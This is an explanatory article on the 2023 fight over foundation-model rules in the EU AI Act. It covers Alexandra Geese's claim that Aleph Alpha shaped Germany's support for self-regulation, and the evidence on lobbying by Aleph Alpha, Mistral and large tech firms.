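# Alexandra Geese's criticism of the German government and Aleph Alpha over foundation-model rules in the EU AI Act

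## The 2023 dispute over foundation models in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and by the autumn of 2023 the EU's institutions were in the last stage of negotiating its text. That November, the governments of Germany, France and Italy asked that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead of duties written into the law. Foundation models are large AI models, trained on broad data, that companies can build into many different applications. Alexandra Geese, a German Green member of the European Parliament, criticized the German government's position and attributed it to the influence of Aleph Alpha, an AI company in Heidelberg.

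Germany's Economy Ministry, run by Robert Habeck, the vice-chancellor and a Green like Geese, shared responsibility for the subject with the Digital Ministry, run by Volker Wissing of the FDP, a pro-business liberal party. Jonas Andrulis was the founder and chief executive of Aleph Alpha, which developed its own foundation models. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, noted that the company had money from the German groups SAP and Bosch. France had a comparable start-up in Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O led its lobbying and had been President Macron's digital minister until 2022.

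### From rules for uses to rules for models

The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few outright. SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) gives the example of social scoring, which means classifying people by their behaviour. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, must meet a long list of requirements. Most other uses face light rules or none.

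The Act's risk categories work well enough when a system's purpose is known. A foundation model has no single purpose. The same model can draft a poem or rank job candidates, so nobody can put it in a risk category until a company has built something on it. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no provisions for such models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, governments began to add some that same year. Slovenia, then chairing the Council, suggested that general-purpose AI should fall under the Act only when someone used it for a regulated application. Later drafts under the French and Czech chairs went further and imposed duties on general-purpose AI that might end up in a high-risk system.

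OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew public attention to a problem in drafting the law. ChatGPT is an application built on models including GPT-4, which other companies can also build on. Meyer explained that a law covering only applications would apply to ChatGPT but not to GPT-4.

Parliament chose to cover both. On 14 June 2023 it adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and the position included a new Article 28b on foundation models. The article, as the European Parliament (2024) printed it in the EU's Official Journal, applied to every provider, including those who gave their models away under open-source licences. Before putting a model on the market, a provider would have to:

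- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only training data that had gone through suitable checks, including checks for bias;
- test the model for performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, among other properties, with methods such as evaluation by independent experts;
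- limit and measure its use of energy and resources;
- write technical documentation and instructions for the companies that would build on it;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of models that generate text, images, audio or video would also have to make clear to people that they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

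A small firm that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model has to show that the product meets the Act's requirements, which is hard to do without knowing how the model behaves. The documentation duty in Article 28b made the model's developer responsible for supplying that information.

### How a trilogue works

Parliament's vote alone could not make the AI Act law, because under the EU's ordinary procedure Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, must approve an identical text. They usually negotiate this text in trilogues, closed meetings in which the Commission also takes part. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, but Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counted 973 of them in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term.

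Each side has a negotiating mandate. A rapporteur leads Parliament's team, and shadow rapporteurs negotiate alongside for the other political groups. The AI Act had two rapporteurs, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache. The country holding the rotating presidency negotiates for the Council, which in the second half of 2023 meant Spain. Staff work through the details in technical meetings, and politicians settle the hard points in a smaller number of political meetings. The negotiators use a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the compromise. If they reach a provisional deal, the Council and the full Parliament still have to approve it.

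So a presidency can only bargain with what its fellow governments will support. Spain lost that support in November.

### The tiered approach

The negotiators first responded to Article 28b by proposing to keep duties for foundation models but divide those duties into tiers. The Commission orally suggested a "two-tier compromise solution" at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). Basic good practice, such as documentation and testing, would apply to all foundation models, and further requirements, such as outside audits, would apply to some.

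Spain developed this into a three-tier proposal for the next political trilogue, on 24 October. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry statement that Aleph Alpha co-signed, describes the tiers. The first set transparency requirements for all foundation models. The second would cover "very capable" models, as measured by the amount of computation used in training. The third was for general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users. The signatories objected to the computing threshold, not to tiers as such, arguing that the amount of computation has no bearing on how risky a model is. They proposed their own scheme, with mandatory documentation for every model.

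After the October trilogue a deal along these lines looked likely. Parliament's negotiators had given up on identical duties for everyone, and the heavier duties would have fallen mostly on American companies. Under a Spanish draft text, which Taylor Wessing dates to 5 November, every provider would supply technical documentation and proof of compliance with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also register them, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. The Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the Act taking effect, while Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself. Two days after the draft, Spain added an enforcement scheme. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes it as giving the Commission sole power to investigate compliance with some of the duties, and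 access to the models where necessary.

### The breakdown of 9 and 10 November

By then, Habeck had already met his French and Italian counterparts, Bruno Le Maire and Adolfo Urso, in Rome on 30 October, where the three publicly called for an "innovation-friendly" AI Act. Citing anonymous sources, Mukherjee, Foo and Coulter (2023) reported for Reuters in *EU countries thrash out their position on foundation models* that France used this meeting to win Germany and Italy over to its proposal, and that the negotiations had gone smoothly until then. If the sources were right, France influenced the German position at least partly, and Aleph Alpha alone cannot explain it.

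France, Germany and Italy openly opposed any rules for foundation models on Thursday 9 November, in the Council's telecommunications working party, a technical committee of officials from the member states. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) places Parliament's walkout on the following day, at a technical trilogue on foundation models. Parliament's representatives left together because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate, reportedly ending the meeting two hours early. Taylor Wessing places the walkout at Thursday's meeting, but seems to confuse the two events, since Parliament has no seat in a Council working party.

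Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German conservative member Axel Voss, was on Parliament's side that day. He told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as they left he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday he again thought the odds were even.

### The non-paper of 18 November

On 18 November 2023, the governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated a short non-paper, the EU's term for an informal position paper, titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. Most of it concerns foundation models.

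The governments' proposal held that the Act should regulate the application of AI and not the technology as such. On this view, the "inherent risks" lie in what people do with a system. The governments therefore separated models from general-purpose AI systems and accepted rules for the systems. Wissing told Reuters, in a report carried by Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), that "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology" if Europe wants to compete at the top level. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in Habeck's ministry, defended the proposal as a balance between opportunity and risk in a field that was not yet defined technically or legally.

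The governments opposed "un-tested norms" for the models themselves and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They also rejected the two-tier approach. According to Reuters, they reasoned that lighter rules for smaller European providers might look like an advantage but could lead to less trust in those providers and therefore fewer customers.

Each developer would have to publish a model card, a technical description of how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The non-paper's examples of what a card could include, drawn from existing industry practice, were the number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns in training), the intended uses, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

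A European governance body could help write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies could report a developer's breaches to this body, which should make suspected violations public. Sanctions would not apply at first but could follow after an observation period of unstated length.

The meaning of "mandatory" here is unclear. The non-paper identifies the model card as the mandatory element, which suggests that no developer could opt out of publishing one. But the governments cited two precedents for their codes, the G7's Hiroshima process and Article 69 of the draft Act, and both relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters described the commitments as voluntary and binding only on providers that signed up, which would let a developer avoid them by not signing. The non-paper also leaves open whether the Act would contain the duty to publish a card. If it did, "mandatory"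 would mean a legal obligation with no penalty for the time being. Otherwise it would mean little more than a promise, and a developer that broke it would face bad publicity.

The non-paper set several conditions for penalties. Developers would have to breach the transparency requirements repeatedly, someone would have to observe and report the breaches, and the developers would have to leave them uncorrected. A sanction system "could" follow only after an analysis and an impact assessment. As the non-paper was worded, only transparency failures counted towards sanctions, so a developer that published an accurate card for an unsafe model would not have triggered the process.

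Still, the sides were closer on some points than the dispute suggests. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, observed that Parliament, Spain and the three governments all wanted some form of mandatory transparency. Voss argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which were what Parliament wanted in the Act.

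### Votes in the Council and the deadlock at the end of November

Germany, France and Italy could hold up the law because a qualified majority in the Council needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) sets out the official population figures for 2023. Germany had 18.59% of the population, France 15.16% and Italy 13.32%, or about 47% in total. The other 24 states had about 53%, well short of the threshold.

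Accounts of the dispute tend to leave out that a blocking minority must include at least four states. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* explains this requirement, which prevents the largest countries from stopping a law by themselves. If only three states vote against, the population test falls away and the law passes. Germany, France and Italy therefore needed one more government to vote against or abstain, since an abstention counts as a vote against. Any government would do, even Malta's, with 0.12% of the population. They probably found one easily. In mid-November Mangin, in *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, wrote that "several Member States, including France and Germany" opposed the Spanish approach. By 21 November Table.Media saw no prospect of a qualified majority for statutory rules on foundation models.

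On 19 November, the Commission proposed a compromise text that replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". All such models would need model cards. Models that posed a systemic risk, at first measured by computing power, would face extra monitoring, and non-binding codes of practice would show providers how to comply. The text did not mention sanctions. It became the new basis for the talks, though Parliament had wanted much more. An unnamed parliament official had called the non-paper "a declaration of war" in a Euractiv article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023).

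Negotiators met again on Monday 27 November but made no progress on foundation models. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, Parliament's negotiators were now willing to accept a code of conduct if it came with basic obligations and if models with systemic risks faced binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

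Spain took a revised mandate to the member states' ambassadors on 1 December. Table.Media reported that France still insisted on what it now called "regulated self-regulation", while other countries were somewhat more flexible. The last trilogue of the year was due on 6 December. Belgium would then take over the presidency and have only a couple of months to finish the law before the European elections of June 2024 halted the process.

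## Geese's case against self-regulation and the replies to it

Alexandra Geese worked as an interpreter at the European Parliament before winning a seat there in 2019. She was the Greens' shadow rapporteur on the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. She also sat on the internal market committee, one of the two that prepared Parliament's position on the AI Act. But she did not negotiate the AI Act for her group; Sergey Lagodinsky, another German Green, was a shadow rapporteur on it.

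Geese's criticism was awkward for her party, the Greens. She had been in their delegation to the digital policy working group when the party negotiated its coalition with the Social Democrats and FDP in 2021. Two years later she was criticizing that coalition over a digital law, and a Green, Robert Habeck, ran one of the two ministries responsible.

In 2023, Geese claimed that Berlin was wrong to support self-regulation for foundation models and that Aleph Alpha's influence explained its position. None of the sources cited here quotes her directly from that time, so her wording, the exact date and her detailed reasons remain uncertain. The fuller arguments against self-regulation given here come from Lagodinsky, the law professor Philipp Hacker and the researcher Jascha Bareis, and Geese may not have agreed with all of them.

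Her two claims are independent. Self-regulation could be bad policy even if no company had asked for it, and a government can adopt a sensible policy after listening to a lobbyist.

### Other opponents of the non-paper

In Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules*, Lagodinsky said that self-regulation did not "sufficiently reply to the concerns" about powerful AI systems. He wanted transparent rules that would last as the technology changed and leave it room to develop in Europe, and he thought Parliament's text provided them.

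This position also had support outside the Greens. Meyer reported that Axel Voss, the German conservative, wrote that Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal. A meeting of the shadow rapporteurs planned for Monday 20 November fell through, and Table.Media expected agreement to be very difficult. According to Digital Watch (2023), Parliament would accept codes of practice, but only as an addition to binding transparency requirements for all foundation models.

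In Germany, a group of AI experts wrote to the government on 28 November to warn against dropping foundation models from the Act. Two days later Table.Media reported that the German data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation.

### Who can find and correct a flaw

Much of the dispute is about who can fix a faulty model. For example, a company that buys access to a foundation model and builds software for sorting job applications can test the finished software and filter some of the output. It usually can't inspect the model's training data, and it can't retrain the model. If the model has learned to rate applicants with foreign names lower, the company may notice the pattern but will have trouble removing the cause.

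Bareis made this point more broadly in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). Developers design foundation models for others to adapt to many tasks, so one model's security gaps or biases can end up in products for hospitals, schools and banks. Only a few companies have the computing power and data to build them. He concluded that the models need thorough assessment before they enter society and favoured the tiered approach, under which the most powerful models would face adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards.

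The German government replied that risk arises when a model is used. Habeck took much the same position as Volker Wissing after the Rome meeting in October 2023. "We need an innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI," he said in a statement quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels. Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association, agreed. In *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a press release of 23 November, it urged the EU to keep the Act's risk-based approach and argued that a model's provider cannot foresee everything customers will do with it.

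Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, made the same argument in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Mensch compared foundation models to an engine and to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than the language. He saw no reason in the behaviour of language models to treat them differently.

This argument has some merit. The harm a bias does depends heavily on where the model is used. A model that favours men's names does more damage in a recruitment tool than in a program that writes poems. Testing the model alone will not find every problem that arises in a particular use.

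The comparison with C is weaker. C has no built-in tendency to favor one job applicant over another, whereas a language model picks up tendencies from its training data before any customer builds anything with it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for rules on foundation models, also disputed in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) that a model is merely a component. Companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, so the model is itself a product on the market.

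Parliament's Article 28b required providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, so Bitkom's point about unforeseeable uses is weaker against it than against a duty to prevent all harm. A developer could reasonably worry about what a court would later consider foreseeable, and Bitkom did complain about legal uncertainty, citing questions about the EU's data protection law that were still open after five years. That is a reason to draft the duty more precisely, but it doesn't explain how the maker of the recruitment software is supposed to repair a model it can't change.

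The model card gave the governments a partial answer. If it included the results of bias studies, the recruitment company would at least know what it was buying, but the card would not require the developer to correct anything.

### Who pays for compliance

Companies that build high-risk products on a model still have legal duties even if the model's developer has few. Bareis therefore argued that the three governments' proposal would shift "all compliance and liability costs" from the largest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies. "All" is an exaggeration, since developers would still have had to produce model cards, but Bareis was right that the proposal would shift costs to those firms and agencies.

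Suppose, using invented figures, that checking a model for bias costs €100,000 and that 200 firms build on it. If every firm has to do the check separately, the total cost is €20 million, mostly for repeating the same work, instead of €100,000 for the developer to do it once. The real saving would be smaller, because each firm would still need to test its own product.

The same figures also show why a small developer might object. A developer with 200 customers can recover the €100,000 by charging each of them €500, but one with ten customers would have to charge each €10,000. Fixed costs like this favour large developers, most of which were American in 2023.

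In a July 2023 position paper, before the dispute broke out, the German AI Association (2023), which represents AI companies, warned that the Act could burden European AI companies with disproportionate costs and leave them at a competitive disadvantage. It still wanted foundation models to face transparency and data governance requirements in proportion to the level of risk, which is closer to the tiered approach than to what the German government proposed four months later. In a statement on 30 November, the German AI Association (2023) welcomed efforts to find a middle way between the three governments and Parliament.

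Smaller businesses did not all want the same thing either. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Save the EU AI Act*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, with 45,000 members, opposed the three governments' position. That makes sense if most of its members buy models rather than build them. The institute was campaigning on the issue, so its description of who was on which side deserves some caution, but small companies that buy models do have different interests from those that build them, and a government that wants to help small companies has to decide which group to help.

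It's also doubtful that compliance was the main obstacle for European model developers. At a January 2024 briefing with Hacker, organized by the Science Media Center (2024), a German press service for science journalists, one argument was that compliance costs were a considerable hurdle for small and medium-sized firms, particularly in high-risk fields, but typically no problem for start-ups building advanced foundation models, because those models are already so expensive to develop. If that is correct, the German government was offering relief to the companies that needed it less. The argument is weaker for time than for money, though, because a start-up with a few dozen engineers may not want to assign three of them to documentation even if it can afford their salaries.

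### Model size as a measure of risk

The tiered approach offered a way to protect small developers. Open Future, a think tank that works on open digital policy, supported the approach. It argued in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* that the Act could, under certain conditions, cover foundation models without putting open-source developers at a structural disadvantage. It also saw key elements of its own earlier proposal in Spain's proposal, which reserved some of the more demanding duties for models used at scale.

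Bitkom objected that a model's size is a poor indicator of its risk, and on that narrow point it was probably right. A small model that helps decide who receives a loan can do more harm than a huge one that summarizes meetings. Spain's computing threshold was only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and an even less direct measure of what people will do with it.

Still, a threshold can be useful if it identifies the models that are worth the expense of examining, even if it can't tell which are dangerous. The Digital Services Act, which Geese had helped to negotiate, takes roughly this approach. It puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU because a fault on such a platform affects a lot of people, and it doesn't assume that each platform is harmful. Users are harder to count for a foundation model, because the developer may not know how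 many people use products built on it. Even so, a user threshold would have met part of Bitkom's objection, and Spain used one for its third tier.

The objection to a size threshold is also hard to reconcile with the concern for small developers. Without a threshold, the law must apply the same rules to Aleph Alpha and OpenAI, whether strict or light, and the three governments chose light rules for everyone. They had argued that lighter rules could make customers trust smaller providers less. But if customers value strict rules that much, European developers had more to gain from binding duties than from a code without penalties.

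### When a company leaves a voluntary code

Hacker, who teaches law at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt an der Oder, opposed self-regulation because companies can withdraw from it. At a briefing by the Science Media Center (2023) on 7 December, he gave the example of Elon Musk, who had done so with Twitter. Twitter had left the EU's voluntary code of practice on disinformation in May 2023, and the code gave the Commission no way to make it stay.

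The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms that August and required Twitter to assess and reduce the risks of disinformation. Codes under that law help companies meet their duties, but a company that leaves a code still has those duties. Parliament wanted a similar arrangement for foundation models.

Whether Hacker's objection applies to the non-paper depends on what "mandatory" means there, which is unclear. The comparison with Twitter is close if only the code required publishing a model card, but weaker if the Act itself did.

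Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. He thought the proposal amounted to "lofty ethical principles" with no outside check, and that companies had long used such principles to escape legal regulation. His criticism is somewhat unfair, because the non-paper provided for a European body to help monitor the cards and allowed for sanctions later. But those sanctions were too distant and conditional to worry a developer in 2024.

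Bitkom repeated its opposition to fixed rules for models and its support for mandatory self-regulation in *Europa vor entscheidender Weichenstellung bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023), published on 5 December, the day before the final trilogue. Probably the best argument on this side came from Franziska Brantner, who argued for the economy ministry that the field was not yet defined technically or legally. Developers' testing methods were changing quickly, and a code is easier to rewrite than an EU law.

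That is a good reason to keep technical detail out of the Act, but less clearly a reason to leave out the duty itself, because a law can require a developer to test its model and leave the choice of tests to a code that experts revise every year. This was the government's strongest argument, and Parliament's offer to use codes alongside binding requirements already largely addressed it.

Wissing and others worried that regulation would hold Europe back against other countries. Bareis replied that the United States was itself moving towards regulation. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government. The order weakened the claim that Europe would be acting alone, but this reporting requirement was much lighter than the duties listed in Article 28b, and President Trump revoked the order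 in January 2025.

### Geese's later statements

In early 2024, after Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral, Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying on the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory reported the request without naming the members, so the request is not evidence of what Geese thought.

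Her own later statements are about AI and digital rules more generally. On 19 November 2025 the Commission published its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law, including the AI Act. Responding the same day, Alexandra Geese (2025) agreed that Europe needed "clarity and efficiency" but opposed seeking them through "deregulation that rewards Big Tech and erodes our digital sovereignty". She added that three political groups and 127 civil society organizations had criticized the plans after they leaked earlier that month.

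By the following summer her language was blunter. In a newsletter of 28 June 2026, Geese (2026) rejected the idea that only experts can understand AI laws, and urged her readers to tell friends and colleagues about the AI lobby's plans. She called the matter "quite simple", writing that a small group wanted to use AI to add to its wealth, and that the climate, the environment and ordinary people would suffer as a result. By then she was a full member of Parliament's industry committee, according to *Alexandra Geese*, her profile on the Greens/EFA website.

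These statements fit her position in 2023 fairly well. She still opposed weakening the rules and saw industry as benefiting from the change or driving it. Her target had shifted from Aleph Alpha to Big Tech and the AI lobby as a whole. In 2023, supporters of lighter rules had argued that Europe needed strong AI companies of its own. Geese now used sovereignty as an argument against deregulation, which she said would strengthen the American companies on which Europe already depends. She could hold that view and still favour lighter duties for a small European developer, and her remarks on the Omnibus and the AI lobby don't show whether she does.

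## Aleph Alpha's access to the German government and its influence on policy

Geese claimed that Aleph Alpha shaped the German position. For that to be true, ministers must have agreed with the company because of what it told them. There is good evidence that ministers met the company and later largely agreed with it, but much less evidence that the meetings caused the agreement.

Much of this evidence comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying. LobbyControl published its findings in January and March 2024. Geese made her accusation in 2023, so it did not rest on these publications, and the two groups' conclusions are not necessarily hers.

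### What Aleph Alpha asked for

Jonas Andrulis gave his objections to the AI Act at a hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee on 24 May 2023, three weeks before the European Parliament adopted Article 28b. In his written statement, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, he asked how a small or medium-sized company could ever meet the draft article's duty to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. He said it would need expertise in constitutional law, environmental protection, health and safety, at a cost nobody could predict. He had similar objections to the technical documentation, the summary of copyrighted training data and the testing with independent experts, so he objected to most of what the article would have required of him.

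He also argued that the rules would help his largest competitors. Aleph Alpha had raised €28 million by then, which he put at three orders of magnitude less than OpenAI. Rich foreign companies could hire many lawyers to handle documentation and risk assessments, he wrote, so it was no surprise that they were calling for strong regulation. Aleph Alpha's customers were already raising the future rules in contract negotiations, which cost the company money.

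Andrulis also spoke to the committee by video. According to the hearing transcript, the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), he compared parts of the draft to a rule that would make computer manufacturers responsible for the nasty letters people write on their computers. He said Aleph Alpha could neither foresee nor control what its customers did with its models.

But Andrulis did not ask for models to go entirely unregulated. He thought companies using generative AI in high-risk fields needed transparency about the developer's methods and the ability to run important functions on their own infrastructure. These were also Aleph Alpha's selling points. He told the committee that American providers forced customers into opaque cloud services, while his company had been the first to let users trace where a model's answers came from. So he favoured rules that his company could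 meet more easily than its competitors could.

In private, the company seems to have asked for more. LobbyControl obtained some of Aleph Alpha's lobby papers, and according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the company insisted in them that the law should regulate only the applications of AI models, not the models themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory summarizes the papers without quoting or dating them, so it is unclear whether they were written early enough to influence the position Germany took in early November. The summary is also hard to reconcile with the European AI Forum statement that Aleph Alpha co-signed in 2023, which accepted mandatory documentation for every model.

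### Meetings, spending and public money

Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Robert Habeck and Volker Wissing were among those who met the company. In late August, the government invited Andrulis to its cabinet retreat at Meseberg, where he met all the ministers. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the October meeting of German, French and Italian officials with the tech industry as the culmination of this lobbying, but does not name the companies that attended.

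Two meetings a month at this level is a lot for a start-up. It is harder to tell whether Aleph Alpha got more than other companies or critics of the industry, because there is no similar count for them in Berlin. For Brussels, LobbyControl's *EU-Lobbyreport 2024* (Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt, 2024) reported that the Commission's top officials held 120 meetings on AI regulation in 2023, of which 93 were with companies and their associations and 21 with civil society. The Meseberg invitation is better evidence of special treatment than the 12 meetings, since very few companies get to speak to a whole cabinet.

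It is also unclear what the 12 meetings were about. Some could have been mainly about contracts or industrial policy, since Aleph Alpha wanted the state to be its customer as well as to regulate it leniently. In his Bundestag statement, Andrulis asked for simpler procedures for companies that work with public authorities, and suggested that digital government might depend on having a European AI. In September 2023, the IT company Materna announced a partnership to bring Aleph Alpha's models into public administration (Materna, 2023).

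Aleph Alpha spent little on lobbying. For 2023, it declared costs of €30,001 to €40,000 and the equivalent of 0.35 full-time posts, or less than two days of work a week, in the Bundestag's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). Katzemich and colleagues list annual spending of at least €7 million for Microsoft and €9 million for Meta on lobbying the EU institutions. The registers have different rules, but those differences can't explain a gap of roughly 200 times. Even in 2025, Aleph Alpha spent no more than €60,000 (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026).

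These figures are a limited measure of influence, though, because a large budget pays for staff who can get meetings and draft amendments, and Aleph Alpha's founder could already get meetings with the chancellor. The company first registered on 17 August 2023, about two months after the meetings began. That date alone does not prove a breach, because the duty to register depends on how regularly a company lobbies.

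Aleph Alpha also declared no public grants above €10,000 for 2023. This does not rule out sales to public bodies, since contract payments are not grants. According to its *Get in touch with our Press Team*, Aleph Alpha had a project called F13 in the state of Baden-Württemberg by July 2024. The value of any contracts with the federal government in 2023 is unclear.

On 6 November 2023, three days before Germany openly opposed rules for foundation models, Aleph Alpha announced that it had raised more than half a billion dollars, according to the *Aleph Alpha* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Later reporting found that most of this was a research grant, not an investment in the company. According to Aussiedlerbote's *Aleph Alpha's alleged 500 million financing and the background*, the company reportedly reached the total by adding sales and licensing agreements and promised services to its actual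 funding. The tech analyst Philipp Klöckner called this "a big PR stunt".

Even critics accepted the figure at the time. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published later that month, put Aleph Alpha's new investment at $500 million. German ministers may therefore have thought they were protecting a much stronger competitor to OpenAI than Aleph Alpha was. That would help explain their enthusiasm for the company, but it would not show that the company wrote their policy.

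### The company's demands and Berlin's position by date

Two Bundestag documents help to date the German position. In August 2023 the federal government gave written answers to questions from Die Linke, a left-wing opposition party (Bundesregierung, 2023). The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023) contains minutes of a meeting of the digital committee on 8 November, the day before the clash in the Council working party.

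| Period | Aleph Alpha | German government |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to May 2023 | Andrulis objects to most of Article 28b and wants copyright left to other laws | Votes for the Council's position, which includes rules for general-purpose AI systems |
| June to August 2023 | Meetings with ministers begin; Andrulis attends the Meseberg retreat | Bundesregierung, 25 August: foundation models are not high-risk in themselves; review of possible rules continues |
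| September and October 2023 | Meetings continue | Habeck calls for "innovation-friendly" rules after the Rome meeting of 30 October |
| November 2023 | Announces its financing on 6 November | Has a position paper on foundation models by 8 November, opposes any rules for them on 9 November and proposes codes of conduct on 18 November |

In August, the government gave foundation models' lack of a specific purpose as its reason for not treating them as high-risk. Andrulis's comparison with computers rests on much the same idea. The government also wanted any requirements for generative AI to be proportionate and not to cause European developers to delay innovation. Andrulis had complained in May that uncertainty about the rules was already causing such delays.

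However, the government had not rejected binding duties at that point. Die Linke had asked whether foundation models should count as high-risk systems, and Parliament's Article 28b did not go that far either. The government answered that the Council's rules for general-purpose AI systems could address the risks and that its review was ongoing. It had not yet decided whether developers should have to disclose their use of copyrighted training data.

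By 8 November the government's position was firmer. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser, an FDP member of the committee, thanked the government for addressing foundation models in its position paper and warned against overregulating them at European level. Anna Christmann, a Green who was the economy ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, also referred to the paper. She told the committee that the ministry saw copyright as separate from the AI Act but still had to decide how much transparency copyright holders needed. This was close to what Andrulis had wanted in May.

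The German government supported classifying AI by use before the meetings, at least as far back as the Council vote of December 2022. Its rejection of any binding rules for the models themselves appears in these documents only after 25 August. By then, Aleph Alpha had been meeting ministers for weeks and Andrulis was about to go to Meseberg. The timing fits Geese's explanation, but it also fits several others.

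Many people with no stake in the company also accepted its premise. At the November meeting, the CDU's Ronja Kemmer and the Greens' Tabea Rößner both opposed classifying all foundation models as high-risk. Philipp Hacker, the law professor who later argued against self-regulation, told the May hearing that rules for models should be the exception. He said nobody could work through a million possible uses in advance, so risk management should mostly take place at the application level.

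Yet neither Rößner nor Hacker concluded that models needed no binding rules. Rößner favoured a risk-based approach like that of the Digital Services Act, and Hacker wanted minimum standards for every model, for example on training data. Wanting to regulate uses therefore did not necessarily make someone an ally of Aleph Alpha. The government went further than either of them, which needs explaining.

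### Other influences on Berlin

French pressure is probably the best-supported alternative explanation. Reuters' sources said France had won Germany over at the Rome meeting, and a source close to the negotiations told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany increasingly supported the French position. France had its own AI company, Mistral, which was founded in the spring of 2023 and met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, within about two months.

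Mistral's lobbyist, Cédric O, had said as a minister in 2022 that "we need more regulation". A year later he helped start an open letter from 150 European companies against the draft Act. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government, and French senators criticized his conflict of interest. His Mistral shares reportedly earned him €23 million.

There is also more direct evidence of start-ups' influence in Paris than in Berlin. President Macron had Mistral and another AI start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life, he had said something one week and the head of state had announced something based on it the next. A founder has reasons to exaggerate his importance, but there is no comparable statement about Aleph Alpha and Berlin. If Mistral persuaded Paris and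 Paris persuaded Berlin, then Mistral, rather than the company Geese named, helped to shape German policy.

Large American companies had been making the main argument for longer than Aleph Alpha. In March 2023, before Aleph Alpha's 12 meetings, Microsoft told the Commission that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Wissing used nearly the same words in November. Google and Microsoft sent position papers to member states that autumn, and Meta sent a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. Germany's position still differed from Microsoft's. By mid-October Microsoft wanted rules for only the most capable models, but a month later Germany, France and Italy rejected this tiered approach.

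German trade associations also wanted light rules for models, and Aleph Alpha belonged to both Bitkom and the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), so its influence is hard to separate from theirs. Bitkom published a position paper on the subject, *AI Act Trilogue Negotiations on General Purpose AI*. The associations were not determined to stop the law whatever the consequences. In January 2024, when Germany's approval of the final text was in doubt, KI Bundesverband (2024) asked whether the Act's failure might do more damage than its flaws.

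Some of Aleph Alpha's access may also reflect what ministers wanted from the company. In April 2023, two months before the first of the 12 meetings, an internal memo at Habeck's ministry (BMWK) recommended "making the BMWK visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much media coverage. Habeck also said that Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. That view gave him a reason to support a European developer, and Aleph Alpha was the obvious German candidate.

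### Did the meetings change the German position?

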